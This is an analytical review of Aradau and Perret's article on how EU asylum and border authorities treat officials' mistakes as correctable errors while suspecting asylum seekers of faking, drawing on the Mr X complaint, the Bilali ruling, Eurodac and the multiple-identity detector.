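# Claudia Aradau and Sarah Perret on errors, fakes and non-knowledge at Europe's borders

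## What does the article argue, and what does it mean by non-knowledge?

Aradau and Perret (2022), in *The politics of (non-)knowledge at Europe's borders*, argue that European asylum and border authorities treat untruth differently depending on whose it is. When an official misjudges a case or a machine misreads a fingerprint, the authorities call it an error to find, record and correct, and the official or machine remains about as credible as before. When an asylum seeker's story or papers look doubtful, the authorities suspect a fake, meaning a story, document, identity or piece of data made to deceive, even if the asylum seeker was only mistaken.

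Claudia Aradau and Sarah Perret were both in the Department of War Studies at King's College London when the *Review of International Studies* published the article in March 2022. It came out of SECURITY FLOWS, a five-year project that Aradau led with a grant from the European Research Council. King's College London, in *Security Flows*, describes the project as a study of how datafication, the conversion of everyday life into digital data, affects borders. The researchers set out to "follow the data" along migration routes. In their closing report, CORDIS's *Enacting border security in the digital age*, they write that border data often contains errors, which can be especially serious for people who lack the means to get them corrected. In the article, Aradau and Perret examine a related problem, which is whose wrong statements count as mistakes.

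Much of the article's material comes from three EU agencies. The European Asylum Support Office (EASO) helped member states examine asylum claims, and in Greece its own staff interviewed applicants. It became the European Union Agency for Asylum in January 2022. Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, helps member states control the EU's outer borders. eu-LISA runs the EU's large shared databases on borders and migration, including Eurodac, which holds fingerprints and other biometric data from asylum seekers and irregular migrants.

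### Ignorance as something people make

The article builds on research that treats ignorance as something people create and maintain. The historian of science Robert Proctor adopted the word "agnotology" for the study of how they do this. He thought the everyday view, that ignorance is just what people haven't learned yet, left out most of the interesting cases. Proctor and Schiebinger (2008) collected case studies in *Agnotology*.

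In the opening chapter, Proctor separates three kinds of ignorance. The first is the native state, the lack of knowledge from which research starts. The second arises because inquiry is selective. European colonisers, for example, brought home quinine but took no interest in the plants that women in the colonies used to cause abortions, so knowledge of these plants did not reach Europe, even if nobody decided to suppress it. The third is ignorance that people create deliberately. Proctor's main example is the American tobacco industry, which from the 1950s answered the evidence linking smoking to cancer by calling for more research. The companies only had to keep the safety of cigarettes an open question, which kept people smoking and later gave the companies a defence in court.

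Linsey McGoey, a sociologist, studies similar behaviour in politics and business under the name "strategic ignorance". In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) argues that ignorance can be an asset, rejecting the assumption that knowledge is always a source of power and ignorance an obstacle to it. Aradau and Perret use her definition, which covers actions that create or exploit unknowns "to avoid liability for earlier actions". McGoey (2012) gives the example of the financial crisis, in which silence about troubling information let profitable business continue, and the people involved could later excuse their decisions by saying they had not known.

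The philosopher Charles Mills brought race into the study of ignorance with his concept of white ignorance, which Ferner and Mills discuss in *Ignorance, Innocent and Otherwise*. Mills defines it as ignorance that results from white racial domination and helps sustain it, and contrasts it with innocent ignorance, such as our ignorance of undiscovered planets. White ignorance is not innocent, because the relevant knowledge is available and people have motives for avoiding it. The concept covers false beliefs as well as missing ones, which makes it useful for a study of error. Aradau and Perret see something like white ignorance in an NGO's complaint about EASO's interviewers, which blamed abusive treatment on the interviewers' lack of knowledge.

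McGoey (2024), writing from within the field, has since objected in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology* that the concept groups very different people together. She contrasts a 74-year-old bartender and cleaner in Florida, who cannot live on her social security, with Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Both are white, but Rumsfeld had far more power to decide what others would know. A similar worry applies to Aradau and Perret, who treat "experts" and "migrants" as two fairly uniform groups. A caseworker on a Greek island and the management of an EU agency both count as "experts", though they may not have the same freedom to dismiss something as an error.

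Stephan Scheel's work on migration statistics is the closest to the article's own subject. In *The politics of expertise and ignorance in the field of migration management*, Scheel and Ustek-Spilda (2019) critically examined an interactive world map that the International Organization for Migration put online in 2016. A user could click on a country and see exactly how many people had moved there from any other. The number leaving one country for another always matched the number arriving, which is not the case in real statistics. For 2015, the UK reported 42,403 immigrants from Poland, while Poland reported 11,682 emigrants to the UK. The map's numbers matched because its makers took UN figures for the immigrants living in each country and also used them as the number who had left their countries of origin.

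Scheel and Ustek-Spilda call this practice omission, and they describe three more. Compression puts figures from incompatible methods on one map. (In Estonia, recorded immigration rose from 3,904 in 2014 to 15,413 in 2015, largely because statisticians had changed how they counted.) Deflection sends users to outside web pages for an explanation of the methods, and sanitising removes the messy parts from the notes on how statisticians produced the data. Following McGoey, they hold that ignorance can be strategic without being conscious, for instance when information gets lost between professions.

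Such gaps can influence policy. Scheel (2021), in *The Politics of (Non)Knowledge in the (Un)Making of Migration*, examines the "deportation gap", the difference between the number of people whom states order to leave and the number who go. Politicians cite it to justify tougher return policies. Scheel finds that a significant part of the gap comes from records that fail to register people's departures.

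### Why "non-knowledge"?

Aradau and Perret use "non-knowledge" as an umbrella term for what stands opposite knowledge, including ignorance, uncertainty, secrecy, error and fakes. They prefer it to "ignorance", which many writers use for the whole field. Following the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Peter Wehling, they note that ignorance sounds like a reproach. The more important reason is that the word is too narrow. Scheel and Ustek-Spilda reserve it for cases in which someone obscures or suppresses available knowledge. Aradau and Perret also cite a 2017 article by Aradau, which warned that grouping everything under ignorance draws attention to what people have ignored and away from the different ways in which not-knowing comes about.

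Errors fit badly under that heading. An official who writes down the wrong nationality has a definite but false belief, and may have formed it without anyone hiding anything. Fakes fit even worse. Someone who forges a birth certificate knows that it is untrue, so the only person who doesn't know is the officer who has to inspect it.

It is less clear that errors and fakes belong together under the new heading. An error is a false belief or a wrong result, while a fake is an object or statement that could cause a false belief in somebody else. Aradau and Perret call non-knowledge a "heuristic device", a tool for noticing things, which spares them a strict definition but leaves the term without obvious limits. This probably does their argument little harm, because they want to know how officials come to treat something as an error or a fake, not to classify errors and fakes themselves. They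 use the French philosopher Michel Foucault's word "problematisation" for the way a practice comes to be defined and handled as a certain kind of problem. A hostile asylum interview, for instance, could count as abuse, a lack of training or an error of judgment, and each description calls for a different response.

### Power that represses and power that produces

The article's main criticism of earlier research also draws on Foucault. In lectures in Paris in 1975, he contrasted two ways of exercising power. One is to exclude or silence people, as in the exclusion of lepers. The other is to observe people, collect knowledge about them and shape how they live, as in a town under plague, where inspectors visited the houses every day and kept registers of the inhabitants. This second kind of power is productive, and what it produces includes kinds of people. Aradau and Perret use "subjectivity"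 for the kind of person that others treat someone as being, such as a trustworthy expert or a suspected deceiver.

Aradau and Perret accept that scholars of ignorance already describe it as something people make, but they argue that most of these studies show only what it takes away from migrants. They cite Enrica Rigo, who observes that statistics on border crossings leave out how many times the same person has crossed and how long she was stuck on the way. Katerina Rozakou describes officials in Greece who did not record arriving refugees, and Nora Stel finds that authorities in Lebanon kept the position of Palestinian refugees in unofficial camps ambiguous, which made it hard to hold anyone responsible. Aradau and Perret add that non-knowledge can also give people a character. Talk of errors presents the caseworker as a careful professional who learns from mistakes, while talk of fakes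 presents the applicant as a cunning person who knows too much.

This criticism of the field is partly fair. Aradau and Perret support it with a list of ways to produce ignorance, from neglect and secrecy to the destruction of documents, all of which do take knowledge away. But the list comes from Proctor and Schiebinger's preface, not from Proctor's chapter, which the article cites, and the chapter is less one-sided. Proctor describes ignorance there as an "active production", and his tobacco case even includes the creation of a new kind of person. When tobacco companies told courts that everyone had always known the dangers of smoking, they turned the sick smoker into someone who had accepted the risk and was solely to blame. That is already close to what Aradau and Perret are asking for. Their more distinctive contribution is to ask the question about errors and fakes, which they say border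 researchers have rarely studied. For fakes, they name one exception, Scheel's 2019 book on biometric border controls.

The article's three aims follow from this. First, Aradau and Perret want to extend the study of non-knowledge to errors and fakes, starting from what authorities do rather than from existing typologies of ignorance. Second, they want to explain what kinds of people power produces, using Foucault's idea of productive power, though they later also bring in domination, a power relation so fixed that the weaker side has almost no chance of reversing it. Third, they want to show that these kinds of people form a racial hierarchy, and to ask whether non-knowledge could help to challenge it.

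### Composition and juxtaposition

Aradau and Perret base their method on the sociologist Celia Lury's idea of "composition", in which a researcher gathers scattered materials and lets the problem change as new material comes in. They had planned an article about error alone, but they found mistakes and deception so entangled in EASO's documents that they decided to treat the two together. They then followed the theme of fakes through a court case that EASO had picked out in its 2020 annual report on asylum.

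Aradau and Perret pair composition with "juxtaposition", which they liken to collage. They put errors next to fakes and look at what emerges. They say this is not a comparison. Unlike a collage, a comparison needs cases that are alike in most respects, so that the remaining difference means something.

The collection includes a form EASO introduced in 2017 for grading asylum interviews, and a 2018 complaint by the NGO Advocates Abroad about EASO's treatment of an applicant the article calls Mr X. It also includes the case of Mohammed Bilali, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Austria could withdraw protection it had granted through its own mistake about his nationality. The rest is mainly technical reports on biometrics from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, Frontex material on document fraud, and talks at eu-LISA's 2019 conference, where several speakers raised the problem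 of people who appear in the databases under more than one identity.

Material like this is good evidence of how institutions describe mistakes. An agency that prints a form with a column for significant errors evidently expects some and has a procedure for them. The collection cannot show how often officials disbelieve applicants, or how often they accept that an applicant has simply made a mistake. That would require a sample of case files.

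The pairing itself is also a problem. A form for checking interviews is about officials by design, and a text on document fraud is about travellers by design, so part of the contrast was there before Aradau and Perret compared them. This matters because in places they go beyond claiming a suggestive pattern and write that fakes are "reserved to" the way in which authorities represent migrants. A handful of documents of different types cannot establish such a rule. Better evidence would come from texts whose writers could have described the same problem as either an error or a fake, such as guidance to caseworkers on how to treat a wrong date in an applicant's story. The complaint and the court case come closest, since in both an authority had to decide what to call a particular failure and what should follow from it. The argument therefore depends much more on those two cases than on the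 form or the conference.

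## How do the mistakes of officials and machines come to count as errors?

### The grading form

EASO's 2017 grading form covers interviews by national asylum authorities and, in Greece, by EASO's own staff. EASO (2019) explained the method in a later edition of its *Quality Assurance Tool*. An assessor, who may be a supervisor, marks each of 43 indicators of a good interview as correct, a minor error, a significant error or not applicable. The indicators include whether the interviewer let the applicant tell the story freely and took breaks when necessary. An error is significant if it lowers the overall quality of the interview or might change the outcome of the application. Otherwise it is minor.

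The form then calculates each kind of error as a percentage of the indicators that applied. EASO recommends rating an interview as high quality if it has under 20 per cent minor errors and no significant ones, moderate quality if it has 20 per cent or more minor errors, and low quality if it has any significant error.

Suppose 40 indicators apply to an interview. An interviewer who makes seven minor errors has an error rate of 17.5 per cent and still gets the top grade. An eighth error would raise the rate to exactly 20 per cent and lower the grade to moderate. A second interviewer gets 39 indicators right, or 97.5 per cent, but asks an insensitive question about the applicant's sexuality. EASO lists inappropriate or insensitive questions as an example of a significant error, so this interview is graded low quality.

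Aradau and Perret conclude from the form that EASO treats error as a normal part of interviewing that it can measure and keep within limits, and does not try to eliminate it. This is right about minor errors, which an interviewer can make every time without losing the top grade. It is less convincing for significant errors, since one is enough to fail.

Aradau and Perret's argument about who does the judging is better supported. Applicants have no part in the grading, although it protects them in some ways. For instance, the assessor should mark a significant error if the interviewer gave the applicant no chance to correct mistranslations in the transcript.

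The form presupposes what Aradau and Perret call a "vigilant" expert, someone who expects to make mistakes, watches for them and tries to reduce them. They call this attitude a "corrective ethos". Such an expert can admit a mistake and remain credible, because finding it shows that the checks work. But the form doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct the case in which the mistake occurred. EASO advised that an interview that probably did not allow a correct decision might need immediate follow-up, such as a second interview, but left this to the national authorities.

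### The case of Mr X

Mr X, an Algerian, sought asylum in Greece because he feared persecution for his homosexuality. According to Al Jazeera's *Europe breaking own rules to deter asylum seekers* (2019), his partner's family had threatened to kill him if he returned. An EASO interviewer questioned him over two days on the island of Leros in January 2018, asking repeatedly about his sexual preferences and spending little time on the death threats.

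EASO found the problem itself. Every month, at least two of its reviewers examined ten anonymised cases on which EASO had already sent its opinion to the Greek Asylum Service. They then wrote a report for all case officers on what had gone well or badly. In their report of 27 March 2018, the reviewers identified serious errors in Mr X's interview. The European Ombudsman (2019), whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions, later wrote to EASO that the agency did not seem to have tried to put things right for Mr X.

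On 25 April, Advocates Abroad sent EASO three letters, two of them about this interview. EASO did not answer, so the NGO complained to the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who opened an inquiry on 23 July. EASO (2018) replied on 20 September, when it had known about the errors for almost six months. According to the NGO, Greece deported Mr X to Algeria that day. He then went missing, and Advocates Abroad presumes he is dead.

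In her decision of 30 September 2019, European Ombudsman O'Reilly found that EASO had failed to address the serious errors adequately and in time, and that this was maladministration.

The description of the interview changed over time. Advocates Abroad had complained of interviewers who were abusive or poorly prepared, and Mr X's lawyer called this interviewer "hostile and adversarial", "ignorant" about sexual orientation and at times aggressive. EASO replied that the case officer had made "a severe error of judgment" and that the officer's manager should have caught it. O'Reilly then wrote of "serious errors" and "mistakes".

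Aradau and Perret argue that calling the case an error of judgment rather than abuse changed who was responsible and for what. Abuse is something a person with power does to someone else, and it raises the question of what the victim is owed. An error of judgment is a defect in a piece of work, usually remedied by training and closer supervision. EASO also attributed the fault to one officer and one manager, and presented itself as the organisation that had discovered the mistake and whose improvements would benefit future applicants.

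Aradau and Perret's reading is perceptive, but the change of words probably explains less than they suggest. Advocates Abroad also speaks of errors in O'Reilly's summary, though the word may be hers. The NGO clearly held that because EASO knew it had made serious mistakes, it should have told the Greek authorities, who could still act. Calling something an error can therefore strengthen a claim for redress.

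The main obstacle was EASO's view of its mandate. EASO argued that Greece took the final decision, and that its own reviews were meant to improve future work, not to intervene in open cases. It could have made the same argument even if it had admitted to abuse.

The article is also a little unfair to O'Reilly. Aradau and Perret write that she endorsed EASO's view that it had no mandate to seek the return of a deported asylum seeker, but in the decision only EASO states this view. O'Reilly accepted that EASO could not ask the Greek authorities for specific action, but she thought it could have told them about the errors. She also thought that in future it should consider naming the applicant, because an anonymised report might not give the authorities enough to act on.

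Still, her finding was about EASO's slow response to the errors, and she did not rule on whether the interviewer had been abusive. She wrote that the errors "may have contributed" to the deportation. Because nothing could be done for Mr X by then, she made suggestions for the future instead of a formal recommendation. The Greek Asylum Service would not tell Al Jazeera whether it had reviewed his case. Aradau and Perret are right that the inquiry produced lessons for EASO but nobody had to account for what happened to him.

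Aradau and Perret's contrast between errors and fakes also depends on the authorities having disbelieved Mr X's testimony. They write that this was largely why his application failed, but O'Reilly's decision gives no reason for the rejection.

### One bad interview or a systemic problem?

Whether "error" was a fair description depends partly on how common such interviews were. Advocates Abroad had complained about several interviewers and interpreters between 2016 and 2018. EASO answered that the NGO had picked out moments "in isolation" and that these did not reveal a systemic problem. It said, for example, that an interviewer might reasonably refuse a break if there had just been one. It added that the NGO had not shown how far these incidents led to wrong decisions, and that applicants could raise them on appeal.

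Advocates Abroad replied that violations of fundamental rights continued despite EASO's safeguards, and that nobody held those responsible to account. It especially criticised the supervision of interpreters. EASO put the case officer in charge of the interpreter, but an officer who doesn't understand the language cannot easily tell whether the interpreter is doing the job properly. In the NGO's experience, it was often the interpreters who advised the case officers.

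Other evidence supports this. In letters to EASO that Al Jazeera saw, Advocates Abroad listed repeated breaches of procedure in hundreds of transcripts, including failures to establish whether an applicant was a child. Maria Stavropoulou, the founding director of the Greek Asylum Service, called EASO's early caseworkers "very uneven in terms of experience and training".

EASO's point about appeals is weaker than it looks. The European Ombudsman had already closed a complaint about EASO's interviews from the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a German NGO, on the ground that appeals in Greece were the best remedy. ECCHR objected in *European Ombudsperson refuses to hold EASO to account* that the Ombudsman had herself recognised practical obstacles to such appeals.

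None of this shows what share of interviews were bad, since an NGO that helps people with their appeals will see a disproportionate number of bad ones. EASO was better placed to produce a rate, because it reviewed ten cases a month and had a form that calculated percentages, but it does not appear to have given O'Reilly one. Its denial of a systemic problem therefore rested on the gaps in the NGO's evidence. Those gaps were a reasonable defence against the accusation, but they give little reason to believe that the interviews were generally sound.

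### What became of the complaints mechanism?

O'Reilly had asked EASO to set up a complaints mechanism as a priority. Her office reported in *European Asylum Support Office (EASO) accepts Ombudsman's suggestions* that the agency was making progress. Tsourdi (2020), in *Holding the European Asylum Support Office accountable for its role*, thought that the Ombudsman and an internal mechanism together "could go some way" towards securing applicants' procedural rights.

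It took until 2024, by which time EASO had become the EUAA. Meanwhile, a similar case had arisen on the island of Samos, where NGOs wrote to the EUAA in 2022 and 2023 that its caseworkers were failing to explore the experiences of victims of trafficking and torture. They asked it to re-examine individual cases and report any mistakes to the Greek authorities. The EUAA did not reply, and in January 2024 two NGOs complained to the Ombudsman.

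In its defence, the EUAA (2025) wrote that shortcomings were "bound to emerge from time to time" in such complex procedures, and that a framework for identifying and correcting them mattered most. Aradau and Perret had described a similar attitude three years earlier. The word "expert" may also be a poor guide to the people involved. According to the same letter, the EUAA hired the caseworkers and their team leaders as temporary workers through an employment agency, with one team leader for every five caseworkers.

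O'Reilly's successor as European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found in her *Recommendation on how the European Union Agency for Asylum addresses allegations*, dated 2 July 2026, that the new mechanism did not appear suitable for complaints about the content of interviews. It covers only "concrete" violations of fundamental rights, and nobody can use it to challenge a national asylum decision. A complaint made before the decision may therefore be too early, while a later one will probably look like a challenge to the decision. The EUAA has 30 working days to decide whether a complaint is admissible and six months to deal with it, and the asylum procedure apparently continues in the meantime.

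Anjinho also found that the EUAA and the Greek Asylum Service took no action on individual cases even when their joint reviews uncovered mistakes. She again found maladministration, and referred to the case of Mr X. She recommended that the EUAA set up a contact point for reporting mistakes in interviews, and that it quickly tell the national authorities and the applicant about any confirmed mistake. She gave the EUAA until 8 October 2026 to respond.

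Her findings support Aradau and Perret better than the case of Mr X alone does, because they show the same gap persisting under a new name and a new regulation. They also suggest a change to the idea of a corrective ethos, since an organisation can learn from its errors for years without correcting the original ones. During the inquiry, the agency corrected its general practice by introducing its own training plan and making caseworkers write a note on any signs of vulnerability for every file. But it had no procedure for going back to the person whose interview had gone wrong.

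The grading form is still in use, and EUAA's *Quality Assurance Tool* (2024) keeps the same scale but changes the definition of a significant error. An error used to be significant if it lowered the quality of the interview or might affect the outcome, and now it has to do both. An insulting question that could not affect the outcome fits neither the new definition of a significant error nor the definition of a minor one. The gap may just be loose drafting, but it matters for interviews like Mr X's, where part of the complaint was about how the interviewer had treated him.

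### Errors in Eurodac

Aradau and Perret extend the argument to machines with the example of Eurodac, which authorities use to check whether an asylum seeker has already applied in another country. They quote the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which reported that Eurodac's central system rejected some 54,300 sets of fingerprints in 2016 because their quality was too low. They don't say how many sets were submitted that year, so the figure shows that rejections were common but not what share of sets was rejected.

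The FRA attributed the problem only partly to the machine. Some images were poor, and in other cases the fingers were recorded in the wrong order, which suggests a mistake by the person taking the prints. The FRA added that temperature, humidity and the age of the person being fingerprinted can affect image quality, and that poor quality may lead to a mismatch.

A rejected set of prints usually does limited harm, because an official can take them again. A false match is more dangerous because it could attach someone else's record to an asylum seeker. Officials could then mistake the machine's error for an attempt to conceal an earlier application. A missed match hides a record that does exist. In its work on facial recognition, the FRA described a similar tension between stopping innocent people and missing the person the authorities want. It also warned that errors affect women and people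 of colour more, which can lead to discrimination.

Aradau and Perret observe that such reports do not stop the spread of biometrics. Once an authority has accepted a certain amount of error, it can record the errors and keep using the technology. The reports also don't make officials more willing to believe an asylum seeker who disputes the data, although the article offers no case of someone disputing it.

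Their example of resistance is a letter in which thirty NGOs asked Members of the European Parliament to oppose an expansion of Eurodac. The NGOs argued that nobody had proved that facial recognition would make matches more accurate, so the hope of greater accuracy could not justify such a serious interference with fundamental rights. This argument may not last, because it would no longer hold if a system proved more accurate. The letter also raised concerns about taking children's fingerprints and adding more categories of people to the database, which better accuracy would not resolve.

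The EU went ahead with the expansion in 2024, adopting a new Eurodac Regulation that applies from 12 June 2026. It adds facial images and lowers the minimum age for taking biometric data from fourteen to six. It also lets states use coercion as a last resort against people who do not provide their data. Vulnerable people with unreadable fingertips are exempt, unless they damaged their fingertips intentionally. Officials can therefore treat the same unusable print as a technical problem or as a refusal to cooperate, depending on what they believe the person intended.

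## Why are asylum seekers suspected of faking?

### The Bilali case

Mohammed Bilali applied for asylum in Austria on 27 October 2009 and said that he was stateless. By his account, he had lived near Tindouf in Algeria, in a refugee camp controlled by the Polisario Front, the movement fighting Moroccan rule in Western Sahara. He said he had been detained from 2000 to 2003 for trying to escape. He left Algeria in 2004 and eventually reached Austria through Mauritania, Spain, France and Switzerland.

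Austria's asylum office took him for an Algerian. It rejected his application in March 2010 and ordered him to leave for Algeria, but within a month the Asylum Court sent the case back. Aradau and Perret report that the court criticised the office for doing no research on Tindouf, Morocco or Western Sahara. In October 2010 the office again refused him asylum but gave him subsidiary protection, which is for people who do not qualify as refugees but would face a real risk of serious harm if returned. It wrote that he was "probably an Algerian national" and that unemployment, poor infrastructure and instability in Algeria could expose him to inhuman treatment.

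Nobody challenged the grant of protection, so it became final. Bilali appealed against the refusal of asylum and won again in July 2012, partly because the office had only made assumptions about his nationality. His successful appeal reopened the investigation, and the office concluded that he was entitled to Moroccan nationality through his father and Mauritanian nationality through his mother. (Aradau and Perret write that his mother came from Morocco.) On 24 October 2012 the office refused him asylum for the third time, revoked his subsidiary protection and ordered him to leave for Morocco.

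In January 2016 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the revocation but annulled the order to leave for Morocco. According to *Ra 2016/20/0038* (2019), the final ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), the lower court sent the question of his return back to the authorities for a fresh decision, without finding that Morocco would be dangerous for him.

Before ruling, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a state may revoke subsidiary protection when the authority's knowledge of the facts has changed but the facts have not. The question concerned people who had not obtained the protection by misrepresenting or omitting facts.

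The EU directive on who qualifies for protection lists the grounds for revoking it. These include deceit that was decisive in obtaining protection, and cases where the circumstances that led to protection have ceased to exist or have changed so much that the person no longer needs it. The list does not include the state's own mistakes. In *Mohammed Bilali v Bundesamt für Fremdenwesen und Asyl* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union acknowledged this, but added that the directive does not expressly forbid revocation for such a mistake.

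The Court filled the gap by looking at the purpose of protection, which the directive reserves for people at real risk of serious harm. On the facts the Austrian judges had sent, Bilali had never been at such risk. The Court reasoned that if Austria had no right to grant the status, it must have a duty to withdraw it on discovering the mistake. It fitted this conclusion into the rule on changed circumstances. The change usually takes place in the person's home country, but a change in what the host state knows can also count, if it is significant and definitive enough and makes the original fear of harm appear unfounded. The Austrian judges had asked only whether a state may revoke protection in such a case, but the Court held that it must, even if it cannot accuse the person of misleading it.

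Advocate General Yves Bot, who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, had recommended the opposite answer. In *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, Bot (2019) argued that "circumstances" meant objective conditions in the person's home country, because the rule was for people who had rightly received protection and no longer needed it. He considered an authority's knowledge too subjective and changeable a test, and noted that in this case it had changed only because the office finally did the research it should have done at the start.

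Bot proposed that Austria use its own administrative law to annul the original grant of Bilali's status, which would have given him more safeguards. In most member states, Bot wrote, legal certainty normally outweighs the state's interest in correcting its mistakes if the person applied in good faith and cooperated. The Austrian courts would have to consider how long Bilali had been in the country, how well he had integrated and what hardship he would face.

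The Court and Bot both cited the handbook of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, which advises states to annul refugee status that they should never have granted. The Court took this as support for its ruling. Bot thought it showed that annulment was a separate remedy and that the rule on changed circumstances did not apply. His reading seems more natural, but the Court's prevailed, and on 14 August 2019 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof dismissed Bilali's appeal.

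### Was Bilali suspected of deceit?

Aradau and Perret are right that the state in this case could make an error and correct it, while the applicant had no part in the correction. Bilali had said several times, correctly, that he was not Algerian, yet he alone suffered the consequences when the office corrected its error. The Court of Justice did not ask why the office had disbelieved him.

Aradau and Perret are less accurate about deceit. They write that the Austrian court asked whether "a simple error by the authorities" would fall within the scope of "false pretences", as if error might be a kind of fake. Both phrases come from a passage where the court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, explained that the Austrian rule on revocation is not limited to protection obtained by false pretences and therefore also covers a simple error. The court treated error and deceit as separate, and the question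 it sent to Luxembourg excluded deceit.

The misreading matters because Aradau and Perret conclude that "an asylum seeker is always assumed to present fake information", whereas the judges in this case expressly assumed that Bilali had not. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave this some legal weight. A person who loses protection because of deceit also cannot get long-term resident status on the basis of that protection, and a state may withdraw that status if it has already granted it. Neither rule applies when the state made the mistake. The Court added that losing protection did not settle whether Bilali could stay in Austria. In deciding that, the authorities would have to respect his private and family life, and the fact that he had not wilfully misled anyone would be relevant.

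The judges implicitly treated Bilali as honestly mistaken. He said he was stateless, and they decided that he had two nationalities but did not accuse him of lying.

Suspicion played a larger part in his asylum claim. Aradau and Perret report that the office, in its 2012 decision, called his testimony not credible, inconsistent and improbable. The Federal Administrative Court agreed, citing contradictions between his interviews over his detention in the camp. It also cited information that he and his mother had left Tindouf in 1995, five years before he said the detention began. Aradau and Perret do not mention this information. It may have been wrong, but it gave the judges a specific reason to doubt him, which is different from assuming that migrants lie.

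Some of what happened also has a procedural explanation. Venkov, in *Unsettled Status*, points out that Austria had no procedure for determining whether someone is stateless, and that neither Bot nor the Court considered how the authorities should have handled Bilali's claim to be stateless. Venkov thinks such a procedure might have resolved the case much faster. Without one, an official who had to name a country of origin could do little with the answer "none" except doubt it or guess a country.

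### Documents and databases

Aradau and Perret draw their evidence for a more general suspicion mainly from border control. They quote Frontex, which warns that document fraud no longer requires a forged passport. Someone can use a fake birth or marriage certificate to obtain a real passport, or travel on the real passport of a person who looks similar. In either case, an officer examining the passport will find nothing wrong with it. A genuine document is therefore no longer good evidence of who its holder is, so the officer has to check the person as well.

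Such fraud exists, and Aradau and Perret do not deny it. But a false document is weak evidence of a false asylum claim, because a person fleeing a government may be unable to get a passport from it. The directive in Bilali's case partly allows for this, since deceit is a ground for revoking protection only if it was decisive in granting it.

Aradau and Perret find the same suspicion in how speakers discussed "multiple identities" at eu-LISA's 2019 conference. The EU developed its databases on visas, asylum and border crossings separately, so the same person can have several records that differ slightly. Officials may have spelled a name differently, or the person may have married. Aradau and Perret argue that the speakers overlooked such causes and treated multiple identities as "multiple 'fakes'".

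EU law does distinguish identity fraud from innocent matches between records. Under rules from 2019, a multiple-identity detector will compare records across the databases and connect them with coloured links. According to eu-LISA, a white link joins records that legitimately belong to one person, and a green link marks different people with similar names. A yellow link marks a possible match that an official has to check. A red link marks identity fraud or an "unjustified" multiple identity.

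Suppose a woman received a visa under her maiden name and later applied for asylum under her married name. Her fingerprints match but her surnames do not, so the detector creates a yellow link. An official who accepts marriage as the explanation will turn the link white. According to *Multiple-identity detector*, the relevant chapter of the EU regulation, the link becomes red if the official concludes that the records refer to the same person "in an unjustified manner". A red link can also connect two people who have used the same travel document, which would cover the look-alikes that worry Frontex.

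So the system does allow for people who have several identities for innocent reasons. It fits Aradau and Perret's argument better in treating the person as what needs explaining. In a 2025 report that EU Monitor reproduces, the European Commission describes a yellow link as a sign of "a potential issue with the person's identity", though the issue could just as well be a clerk's spelling. There is no colour for an official's mistake, which would presumably become a white link if someone recognised it. In technical rules from 2023, which Eurlexa reproduces, the Commission does give the burden that checks place on people in the databases as one reason to limit the number of yellow links.

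The detector was not yet running in June 2026. That month, eu-LISA launched the new Eurodac, a common search portal and a shared repository of identities, but it was still working on connecting Eurodac to the detector (*EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*, Biometric Update, 2026). It expects the whole framework to be complete by 2027. Once the detector is in use, the share of yellow links that turn white, green or red would be a much better measure of whether the suspicion is justified than anything now available.

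Scheel calls the way border officials talk about such cases the "trickster narrative". In his 2019 book, he describes how they portray migrants as cunning people who will exploit any weakness in the controls. This portrayal credits migrants with what he calls "excessive agency", which security technologies such as biometrics then have to tame. Scheel doesn't deny that migrants sometimes deceive officials, but he describes what they do as "appropriating" mobility, that is, taking for themselves a freedom to move that they are denied under the rules. The officials' narrative leaves out that some people find ways round the visa system because it treats applicants as suspect from the start, its requirements are restrictive and its decisions are hard to predict.

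### Domination and race

Errors and fakes together produce what Aradau and Perret call an inverted hierarchy. Migrants appear to hold the power, because they know who they are and supposedly know how to fool an inspector. Officials appear to know too little and to need more training and technology. But officials still make the decisions, and migrants cannot prove their own authenticity because their word is in doubt.

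Aradau and Perret argue that this is close to domination. Following the feminist scholar Vikki Bell, they describe domination as a "perpetual asymmetry" that is almost impossible to reverse. They compare the asylum seeker's position with that of an abused child who asks for help and whose account adults ignore or deny.

Needing someone else to confirm who you are cannot be enough for domination, because a citizen at passport control or a customer opening a bank account needs the same thing. Asylum seekers differ because they have more to lose and less chance of going elsewhere. They can also go to court, which an abused child generally cannot. Bilali twice got the refusal of his asylum claim overturned and had an order to leave the country annulled.

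Each time he won on asylum, though, the case went back to the same office, which refused him again. After his second win, the office also took away his protection. He could get decisions reversed, but he couldn't change who would make the next one. This is probably the best evidence for domination in the whole case, and Aradau and Perret give it little weight.

Aradau and Perret's argument about race is mainly historical. Colonial powers used science and technology to rule, so the authority that officials now gain from objective methods has a colonial past. They cite the philosopher Achille Mbembe, who describes a "casual and frivolous ignorance" about the colonised that the colonisers passed off as knowledge. In nineteenth-century Europe, fear of impostors and counterfeiters also helped to justify measuring people's bodies to identify them, a practice that biometrics continues. They also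 cite the Fundamental Rights Agency's warning about bias in facial recognition.

This makes it plausible that suspicion follows racial lines, but it does not show how far it does so today. Mr X and Bilali both came from North Africa, and Aradau and Perret include no white applicant for comparison. The EU provided a possible one in March 2022, the month their article appeared, when it gave people fleeing Ukraine temporary protection as a group, without first judging each person's story. Race might be part of the reason Ukrainians did not have to prove themselves in the same way. Another reason is the scale and speed of their flight from an invasion next door, and a study would have to separate the effects of the two.

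### Can an asylum seeker make a mistake?

Aradau and Perret write that migrants "are not allowed to err, but only to fake", which is wrong as a description of the rules. UNHCR advises in its handbook that untrue statements are not in themselves a reason to refuse refugee status, and that the examiner should weigh them in light of all the circumstances. The EU's 2013 directive on asylum procedures required authorities to give applicants a chance to explain inconsistencies. EASO told caseworkers in its 2015 guide to assessing evidence that memory and trauma can distort a truthful account.

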